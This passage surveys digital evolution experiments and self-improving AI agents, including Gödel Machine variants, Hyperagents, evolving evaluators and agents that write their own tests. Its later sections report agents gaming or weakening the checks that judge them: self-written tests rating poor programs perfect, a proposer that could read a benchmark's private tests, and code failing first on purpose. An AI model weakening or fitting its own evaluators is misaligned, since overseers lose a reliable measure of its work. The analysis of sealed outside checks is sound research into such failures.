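Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida, the system that Clune and Kumawat used, in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing computations, such as adding two numbers. Researchers choose which computations to reward.

*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* points out that users still don't set a program's replication rate. That rate depends on how the program's whole genome runs. If a new ability doubles a program's processor time but the extra code triples the steps it needs to copy itself, the program reproduces at two thirds of its former rate. Avida therefore has an evaluator for the chosen tasks and open competition in everything else.

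The choice of which tasks to reward can decide what evolves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions, with larger bonuses for harder ones. The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only that function earned a bonus, it evolved in none of 50. The bonuses for simpler functions rewarded progress along many possible routes without specifying one, and no particular intermediate step was essential. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.

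### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a handwritten program that can copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code instead. Its main experiment used 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and most of the others did nothing.

In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes and ran it. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so the programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. The computer then split each string in half and returned both halves to the pool. It didn't score, reward or delete any program.

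Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers could detect a takeover because a pool of near-identical programs compresses into a much smaller file. Few of these takeovers can have come from a replicator present at the start. In a separate set of 1,000 runs lasting only 128 epochs, three had takeovers, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted a handwritten replicator. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

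Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator arose even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte replicator didn't produce one either.

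A follow-up from the same Google team casts doubt on how much it matters that programs rewrite each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that identifies individual replicators, including those that die out before spreading. They then compared paired programs with programs made of randomly picked bytes.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before finding a replicator |
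|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that paired programs write before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful value made more common | 94,000 |

Pairing found replicators about six times as fast as plain random sampling, but much more slowly than sampling from a well-chosen mixture. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers designed the best mixtures knowing what a replicator needs. For example, the extra value in the last row makes it easier to line up the two halves of the string for copying. Still, the result suggests that interaction isn't especially good at finding replicators. Its main role is to let them spread, because a replicator can't take over a pool of programs that never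 interact.

These experiments come closer than Tierra to selection without an evaluator, since they don't have a reaper. Replicators spread because they overwrite other programs, just as fast-growing bacteria displace slow ones without anyone comparing them. On a two-dimensional grid, different replicators continued to compete long after the first takeover. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe changes in how programs copy themselves and resist being overwritten, not in any ability that a person might want.

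### Why artificial worlds stall

Tierra's environment offers only processor time and memory. Once programs copy themselves efficiently, most new opportunities have to come from other programs. In Ray's long runs without selection on length, communities whose programs had reached 400 to 800 instructions did not settle at much larger program sizes.

Longer genomes also accumulate more errors each time they are copied. Tierra's error rate was about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, an 80-instruction program has an error about once in every 12 to 31 copies, while a 1,400-instruction program averages 0.6 to 1.4 errors per copy. Two communities died out soon after their main programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted".

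To judge whether a world has stalled, researchers need to measure whether evolution is still producing anything useful. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed using persistence as evidence of usefulness. They attach a counter to each genotype and add one for every time step in which it exists. If $a_i(t)$ is the count for genotype $i$ at time $t$, and $D(t)$ is the number of genotypes present, the mean activity is

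$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t).$$

Three genotypes that have lasted 10, 40 and 100 steps have a mean activity of 50. A separate measure, new activity, counts only genotypes that have recently lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

Useless genotypes can also last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the world. Births and deaths happen at the same times in both, but the individuals that reproduce or die in the shadow are chosen at random. Activity counts as adaptive only if it exceeds the shadow's.

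| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | The neutral shadow |
| 2. Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| 3. Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

In Echo, a simulated world by John Holland, agents fight, trade and mate, and their success depends on the other agents present. Echo never reached the third class at any setting Bedau and colleagues tried, and they suspected that no other artificial system had either. For life on Earth, they counted families of organisms in two fossil collections, one covering 7,111 families.

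The contrast in the table is less certain than it looks. Recent fossils are easier to find, so the fossil record exaggerates the growth in diversity. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what to count, so they may miss a new kind of unit. The formal definition of "unbounded" requires growth at least in proportion to time. A world where the number of genotypes grew forever as the square root of time, from 100 after 10,000 steps to 1,000 after a million, would therefore count as bounded. No fossil record is long enough to show what happens as time approaches infinity.

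Passing the test may not mean much either. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which achieved unbounded activity. Maley found the models' success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve something more.

### Bringing back a judge

One response to stalling is to reward novelty. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, published in full in 2011, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours seen so far:

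$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest earlier behaviours and $d$ measures the difference. In one experiment, simulated robots had to get through a maze in which the way out led away from the goal at first. Selection for ending up closer to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Selection for ending up somewhere new solved it in 39.

Novelty search has no fixed ranking, since a behaviour that scores well now will score badly once it is common. But it still has an evaluator, and someone has to decide which differences matter. In the maze, the evaluator compared where robots stopped and ignored how much their wheels wobbled on the way.

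In a large world, most new things are not worth having. OMNI, a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues including Lehman and Stanley, uses a language model to select tasks that people would find interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues support this approach in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) because such models have learned from human text what people find interesting. The language model therefore acts as a judge of relevance, using human standards.

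Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness itself in terms of an observer, who sees a series of products and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error about product $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if there is always a less predictable product further ahead:

$$\text{for all } t \text{ and } T>t, \text{ some } T'>T \text{ has } \ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T).$$

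It is learnable if seeing more products always improves the prediction:

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<T.$$

An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays novel but is not learnable. An error of $T-t$ meets both conditions.

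A system also counts as open-ended by this definition if an observer who has seen $t$ products predicts product $T$ with an error of $1/t-1/T$. This is a weakness in the definition, because such a system soon has almost no surprises left. After 1,000 products, the error for any later one is less than 0.001, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Bedau's test has the opposite weakness, because it counts some kinds of endless growth as bounded.

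Under this definition, whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but too hard for a mouse to learn from and too familiar to surprise an advanced alien. What counts as interesting also depends on which errors the observer cares about. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font.

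The definition doesn't require an open-ended process to have a judge. The observer only watches, so evolution could be open-ended for a biologist who never interferes with it. Hughes and colleagues use the separate term "proxy observer" for something inside the system that uses its observations to steer. They give AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, as an example. A proxy observer may speed up the search, but this is an engineering claim that doesn't follow from the definition.

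Adding a judge doesn't necessarily prevent stalling either. AdA is a game-playing agent whose training tasks were chosen by a program from 25 billion variants, based on how much the agent could learn from them. After about a month, its gains in new abilities started to level off. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that cross them, must also level off once its agents can handle every course it can produce. Hughes and colleagues attribute both limits to the narrow range of tasks, and AdA's also to the size of its network.

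### Storage space as the only reward

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, tried to train a language model using survival instead of reward. The model wrote code and ran it in a simulated computer system. If a run left the model with more storage space than before, the researchers kept the record of that run as training data. After collecting enough records, they trained a new version on them and repeated the process. They argue that storage lets copies of a model persist, so selecting for it makes "proxy optimisation impossible".

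They started three lineages from identical copies of a small model. All three used the same training method up to version 5. After that, Terese continued to train on all the earlier data, Miri used only the three latest sets, and Katalin used the three sets from the best-performing earlier versions. In offline tests, which didn't feed into later training, the models gained the following shares of the available space:

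| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 10.9% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Terese's early jump is striking, but the other two lineages used the same method and barely changed in the first round. Each later method was used on only one lineage, so its effect is also hard to separate from luck. Katalin reached 11.6% at version 10 and then lost most of its gains. Dodgson and colleagues attribute this loss to training on peak performances from different periods, a plausible but untested explanation. Some of what Terese learned transferred to a different operating system, where version 13 gained 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model.

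The claim to have removed proxies is much weaker than these results. The instructions give the model the goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups. The designers chose storage as the resource and say that money could replace it, so storage is itself a proxy. A program measures the change in space and uses the result to decide which records to keep. Altering that measurement would change which behaviour enters the training data, so the program is an evaluator in the same sense as the one in Avida.

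Survival was not at stake either. All three lineages reached version 13, even though Katalin had done badly in version 12. When the models had taken all the space they could or made the simulated system unusable, the researchers supplied a new one, whereas a rat that destroys its food supply doesn't get another.

People also supplied some of the training data. For every 4,500 records from the model, the researchers added 500 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They trained each version from the original model rather than the previous version, which limited how far errors could accumulate.

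The experiment has real outside feedback, since code either gained space or didn't, however confident the model was. But this feedback may have favoured an unhelpful habit. In later versions of Terese and Katalin, the first attempt at writing code almost always failed during the training runs, although most code eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail on purpose because error messages are informative.

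A simpler possibility is that the failures were free-riders, passed on with successful runs without contributing to them, as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. A successful run with no errors added three records to the training data, while one that needed repeated corrections could add up to nine, including the failed attempts. Giving each successful run the same total weight and leaving out its failed attempts would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the habit of failing first is useful in itself, some of it should remain after these changes.

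## What changes when one system both selects and rewrites its own sources of variation?

The model in the storage experiment could change the code it wrote, but not the rule for choosing its training records. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by how much can change. In some, only the agents change, while in others the tasks and feedback change too. A few systems have begun to revise how those changes are made.

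The most ambitious design, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber in *Goedel Machines* (2003), is still theoretical. It is a program that can rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so recent systems test their changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine use AI agents that edit their own code, and they keep an archive of earlier versions. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its own evaluators. Some agents write the tests for their own changes.

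To compare these systems with natural selection, we can ask which parts of the process the process itself can change.

| Process | Source of variation | Selector | Choice of parents | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slowly, through genes for repair and development | Partly, since organisms alter one another's surroundings | Sometimes, through mate choice | Rarely, in major transitions |
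| Self-adapting evolution strategy | Only the size of changes | No | No | No |
| Gödel machine | Yes, after a proof | Yes, after a proof | Only one line | Yes, after a proof |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The agent's code | No | No | No |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | No | Only in a side experiment | Only by adding notes |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | At checkpoints | No | No |
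| Agents that write their own tests | The agent's program | The tests | Only one line | No |

### Step sizes that evolve

Engineers built programs that evolve their own source of variation long before there were language models. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began to develop evolution strategies, which improve a design, such as the shape of a nozzle, by randomly changing its measurements and keeping the best results. In the self-adapting version, each candidate carries its own step size, $s$, which sets how large its changes tend to be. An offspring first alters the step size it inherits and then uses the new one to alter the design, $x$:

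$$s' = s\cdot\exp\big(t\cdot N(0,1)\big),\qquad x' = x + s'\cdot N(0,1).$$

Each $N(0,1)$ is a fresh random number from a bell curve centred on 0, and $t$ controls how quickly step sizes change. The exponential keeps step sizes positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. If $t$ is 0.3, about two thirds of offspring have a step size between 0.74 and 1.35 times their parent's.

The program scores only the design, so a step size spreads by hitchhiking with the good designs it produces, as a mutator does with the beneficial mutations it causes. But a step size can produce a good design within a single generation, so its lineage has little time to die out before that happens.

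To see why this speeds up the search, suppose the best value of one measurement is 0.001 units away. A step improves the design if it goes in the right direction and is shorter than 0.002 units. About one step in 1,250 does this when the step size is 1, compared with 48% when it is 0.001. If the step size were fixed at a value large enough for early progress, nearly every later step would fail to improve the design, while an evolving step size can shrink as the design approaches the best value.

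Shrinking the steps can also trap the search. Near a local peak, small steps do best, even if there is a higher peak further away. Suppose every design more than 3 units to the right is better than the present one, and the step size starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per generation. The chance of jumping that far is 0.135% in the first generation, 0.043% in the second and 0.011% in the third. Even over unlimited generations, the total chance is only about 0.19%. With a step size fixed at 1, the search would have a 74% chance of making the jump within 1,000 generations.

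In 2001 the computer scientist Günter Rudolph proved that self-adaptation can leave a simple evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring stuck at a lower peak forever. Evolved mutation rates in Avida fell too low for a similar reason. A minimum step size prevents the problem, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on self-redesign

Step size is only a small part of a search procedure. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what would happen if an AI could redesign its whole search procedure. Yudkowsky argued that evolution is a poor guide, because its search procedure has barely changed. Selection acts on genes, but "the genes do not turn around and optimize natural selection". He allowed a few exceptions, such as DNA, cells and sex, and noted that biologists organise the history of life around them. Human brains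 can't easily redesign themselves either. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be different, because each improved version could search for further improvements.

Hanson replied that growth had led to new ways of growing before, and that the question was how closely those cases resembled an AI redesigning itself. He brought up Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who wanted to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's small team did not overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains still did most of the work, and the tools did not change those brains.

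A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Let $y$ be a system's capability. If a fixed procedure adds the same amount each year, $y$ grows in a straight line. If the rate of improvement is proportional to $y$, growth is exponential. But improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose that the effort needed for each further gain grows with the square of $y$. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{y}{y^2} = \frac{1}{y},$$

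and $y$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2t}$. Reaching a capability of 10 takes about 50 years, and reaching 100 takes about 5,000. This system keeps getting better at improving itself, yet its progress slows down.

Yudkowsky was right about the contrast with evolution. Selection reshaped variation in some of the experiments with bacteria and digital organisms, but only indirectly. Arguments about evolution can't settle the separate question of whether self-redesign accelerates, which depends on how fast improvements get harder to find.

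### Agents that edit their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. It used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from its archive, favouring agents that had scored well and had few offspring. The language model suggested one new feature based on a record of the parent's attempts, and the parent added it to its own code. The new agent then tried 10 to 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, including those with low scores.

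The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. Its changes included a tool for replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model choose the best. These changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. When the original agent made all the edits, progress tapered off after the early rounds. When the system had no archive and always edited its latest version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive mattered because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. In Avida, programs had to compete for space even while they were less fit than their parents, whereas a weak agent can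 stay in an archive without competing for space.

The design assumes that an agent that gets better at solving software problems also gets better at editing itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore scores an agent by its whole line, pooling the results of the agent and all its descendants:

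$$\text{score of a line} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the whole line}}{\text{tasks tried by the whole line}}.$$

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own result | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| First offspring | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Second offspring | 22 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Whole line | 48% | 56% |

In this made-up example, a system that used only the agents' own results would tend to edit A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on two coding benchmarks, using less than half the processor time on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues also proved that a system given the eventual quality of each line could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, so it ignores any harm done along the way.

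The bacteria that Woods and colleagues studied also won because of their descendants, but their line first had to survive hundreds of generations of competition. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's evaluation looks further ahead than natural selection does. However, a new agent has no descendants yet, so the first estimate of its value is based on its own results.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the agent's code and archive as changeable, and the language model, software projects and test results as given resources. A single fixed program with access to the same resources could, in principle, simulate everything the system does. Self-editing can make a solution much quicker to find, but on this account it can't expand what is computable with those resources.

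### Agents that edit the way they improve

Getting better at writing poetry would probably not make an agent better at editing its own code. To deal with such cases, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit both. The first version of the improving part was given little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. Agents could change their prompts, tools, memory and number of calls to the language model, but not the model itself, the tasks, the evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

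In one experiment, the agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
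|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improving part | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Starting scores of zero make the gains look larger than they are. The first agent scored 0 on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, rather than because the language model knew nothing about papers. One later version accepted 94% of papers and was still right 52% of the time, so fixing the format earned about half the available points. The advantage over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, though it is notable that editable agents could match human engineering.

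The transfer test is better evidence that the agents had learned how to improve. Zhang and colleagues gave agents from these runs a new job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the part that makes improvements and let it produce 50 new versions of the part that solves tasks.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 0.100 |
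| Only the part that makes improvements | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improving part. It had acquired tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons from earlier versions, so, unlike mutation, it could base new changes on a record of why earlier ones had failed. One agent noted that the previous round of changes had made it far too lenient as a reviewer, then added explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

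Again, though, the starting score of 0 came from a problem with the output format. In a longer test, agents could keep editing their improving part for 200 rounds. Those that started with the transferred code reached 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The transferred code gave a large head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

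In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice and soon invented rules that balanced high scores against untried options. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule people had designed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They add that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and that their design only moves the boundary outward.

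### Replacing the judge

The University of Cambridge loop with an archive and a frozen evaluator, described at the beginning, is a simplified account of the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Its name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's idea that species must keep adapting just to keep up with one another. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score, but under strict rules:

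1. Between checkpoints, the system freezes the current evaluator, which grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, possible replacements evolve in the same archive. The system tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that real conferences accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, a replacement takes over only if it beats the current evaluator on the anchor. A tie keeps the current one.
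4. If there is a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

To be cautious, the system compares evaluators on the anchor using a low estimate of each one's accuracy that accounts for how many examples it has judged. With the 5th percentile as the estimate, an evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 64%, and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 73%, so the better-tested one wins despite its lower raw accuracy.

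Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the agents' ranking. Re-scoring agents takes a lot of computation, so the checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, re-scoring takes at most twice the total number of evaluations. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could make the amount of re-scoring grow with the square of that number.

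Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen system with a version of Hyperagents that chose parents by the Huxley method and kept its evaluators fixed. The main test was DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Both systems used the language model GPT-6 Astra and scored their agents with the benchmark's own tests, but the Red Queen system added an evolving reviewer that graded the agents' code. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best Hyperagents agent. At equal cost, the two searches performed about equally well, but only the Red Queen search continued to improve.

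The gap is less certain than it looks. All the percentages for this test fit a total of 112 attempts, which would mean 92 passes against 84. Each system also had only one search, and University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* calls the work preliminary. We also can't infer from the coding result what an evolving judge would do alone, because the ordinary tests were still in place.

Writing research papers is a harder case, since there is no test for a good paper. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the comparison system's writer. Without the reviewer that had evolved in the Red Queen system, the rates were 44% and 26%. But no human reviewers saw the papers. Writers and reviewers could have converged on features with little value, as ornaments and preferences can in runaway sexual selection.

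The researchers found and corrected one such bias. A reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. At the checkpoints, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that the displaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. It ended up with a reviewer that accepted about 30% of each kind and still judged 80% of the human papers correctly. Equal acceptance rates would indicate fairness only if the two kinds of paper were equally good, which nobody has checked.

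The choice of judge can change which proof-writing system scores higher. With the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the best evolved system averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-built one averaged 4.07. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can therefore replace its evaluator, but the main criterion for choosing a new one is fixed from outside. In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits the evaluators to what its examples can measure. They want to add richer objectives and keep the anchor only as a safeguard. Moser and colleagues' example of an agent whose measured score rises while its true score falls shows why this may be difficult. An evaluator can keep improving on the anchor while getting worse at something the anchor leaves out.

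### Agents that write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. Each model could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured how well the programs actually played, but never gave the models this outside check. At the end, GPT-5.5's programs for all five games had perfect scores on the tests it had written.

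| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 272 | 1,669 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 | 42,055 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 879 | 6,952 |

A score of −21 in Pong means losing every point. The other six models also gave high scores to their own poor play. A model's mistake about a game can end up in both the program and its tests, so this can happen without cheating.

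A short calculation shows when more careful self-testing can't help. Let $P_+$ be the probabilities of everything the agent might observe when a change is good, and $P_-$ the same when it is bad. Suppose a gate accepts a change whenever the observations fall in some set $G$. It wrongly rejects good changes with probability $\alpha = 1-P_+(G)$ and wrongly accepts bad ones with probability $\beta = P_-(G)$, so

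$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\big(P_+(G)-P_-(G)\big).$$

If the probability of any set of observations the agent could make differs by at most 0.2 between good and bad changes, then its rates of accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or higher. The same limit applies to anyone else judging from that evidence, and it disappears if the evidence separates good changes from bad ones well.

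Guo and colleagues propose a sealed check. After each round, a program outside the agent's control plays the old and new versions on hidden versions of the game. If the new one is clearly worse, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the check accepted the change, so it can't gradually fit its program to the check. The researchers compared this with several alternatives on Breakout, using six models and three runs for each. Averaging their results over the models gives these scores:

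| Rule for accepting changes | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 |
| The program must beat a trivial one on the agent's tests | 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests must approve, or the old version returns | 9.6 (five models) |
| Sealed outside check | 21.5 |
| The same outside check, with its scores visible to the agent | 15.4 |

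Being able to restore an old version hardly helped when the agent used its own tests to decide. Scores varied widely between runs, but the sealed check gave the best average for five of the six models and tied for best with the sixth. The check relies on the game's own score and gives no suggestions for changes or reasons for its decisions. For tasks without such a score, someone would first have to decide what the check should measure.

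The check can miss a large decline because it compares each version only with the one before and allows small losses. If it tolerated a 5% loss each time, a program could lose 40% of its score over ten rounds without any rejection. The yeast that beat its recent ancestor but lost to an earlier one shows how a series of such comparisons can mislead. Lenski's team avoids this by thawing the original ancestor for comparison, and engineers could likewise keep an early version.

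### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

In all these systems, changes are proposed by a language model whose training already covers much of what tends to work, so the Darwin Gödel Machine could more than double its score with only 80 new agents, whereas a flask of bacteria produces many millions of new cells a day. Directed variation also makes it easier to target the selector itself. Hyperagents shows that the older system's prompt for new features included the benchmark's private tests. The prompt's stated aim was to find improvements that would help with any project, and the transfer to other benchmarks suggests that many did. But a proposer that can read the test can also learn to pass it without becoming more useful. Mutations can exploit a weak selector too, as they did when Spiegelman's RNA got shorter, but they find the weakness only by chance.

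Natural selection can also withstand far more failures. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of causing a fault the system can't undo, a single line has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rewrites. With 20 independent lines, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 9,000. An archive gives some of this protection, but only against faults the evaluation detects. The protection also shrinks if all the lines use the same language model, since they may then share a fault.

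The same problem arises when one model both proposes and judges changes. Suppose 20% of proposed changes have a flaw, and the judge misses a tenth of the flaws. If its mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's, flawed changes that get through make up 2% of all proposals. If the misunderstanding behind half of the flaws also makes the judge miss them, the figure rises to 11%. Drought doesn't have this problem, because whether a plant survives it doesn't depend on any belief about which roots are good.

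The most important difference is whether the system can alter its own selector. Organisms do change their surroundings, sometimes disastrously, but the *Paenibacillus* bacteria that acidified their medium then had to live in it. Similarly, a plant that stopped detecting dry soil would still need water. An agent that weakens its tests changes only the measurement, and its job stays as hard as before. If those tests decide what the system keeps, the weaker agent survives.
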